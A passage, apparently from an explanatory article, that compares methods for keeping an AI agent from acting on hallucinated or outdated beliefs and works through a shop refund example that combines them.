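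People also give wrong answers. In the Battleship game, the human players who answered questions could see the whole board but were right only 92.5% of the time. At that error rate, a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly provides about 0.62 bits of information instead of 1. Real users may be more or less reliable than these players. Still, an agent should generally ask users what they want and look up facts in the system, because a user's belief about an order can also be out of date.

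### The methods side by side

No study seems to have tested all these methods on the same tasks, so the table's entries for hallucinated and stale beliefs are based partly on how each method works.

| Method | Source of evidence | When it acts | Hallucinated beliefs | Stale beliefs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action check | Live system and the agent's record | Before a write | Catches many of those it tests | Catches many of those it tests, but not later changes | Probes and often model calls |
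| Retrieval | Stored documents | Before the model answers | Prevents some by supplying facts | Can create them if the index is old | Keeping the index current |
| Self-critique | What the model already has | After a draft | Catches some, mostly where answers are easy to check | Catches them only if newer evidence is in the context | Extra model calls and spoiled answers |
| Training to abstain | Training questions with known answers | When the model decides whether to proceed | Reduces guessing | Has little effect if the agent is confident | Training and unnecessary refusals |
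| Sandbox | Results on a copy | Before the live write | Exposes those that change the result | Misses changes since the copy | Building and refreshing the copy |
| Undo | Observed effects | After the write | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Saved states and repair work |
| Asking the user | The user | When the request is unclear | Replaces guesses about what the user wants | Helps if the user knows the current fact | The user's attention |

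### One refund

Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "My order arrived broken, please refund it." The customer record lists two orders delivered that day, a kettle and a lamp. It also contains a note that the customer is a premium member, who can get a refund without returning the goods. The shop has already run the agent on copies of old refund requests in a sandbox. The agent could then combine the other methods like this:

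1. It asks the customer which order was broken. This comes first because the later steps depend on the answer, which is the kettle.
2. It retrieves the refund policy from an index that has retired older versions.
3. It works out the amount, £80 less a £5 voucher, and reviews the sum. Self-critique suits this step because all the numbers are in the context.
4. It looks up the kettle order and the membership in the live systems. The note about premium membership may have been true only when someone wrote it.
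5. If the membership system doesn't respond, the agent abstains and passes the case to a member of staff.
6. Otherwise it issues the refund with a conditional write, in case a colleague has just refunded the same order.
7. The payment system holds the money for an hour, so that staff can still cancel a mistake.

How much each step helps depends on which errors the shop makes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 refunds would otherwise go wrong: 40 because the order or membership has changed, 30 because the agent picks the wrong order, 20 because the policy is outdated and 10 because of bad arithmetic. A perfect check of the order and membership would prevent the first 40, and running the same check twice would prevent no more. Asking which order the customer meant would prevent about 28 of the 30 wrong-order errors if customers answered as accurately as the Battleship players. If customers rarely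 had two recent orders, asking would prevent far fewer errors, and keeping the policy index current might be more useful.
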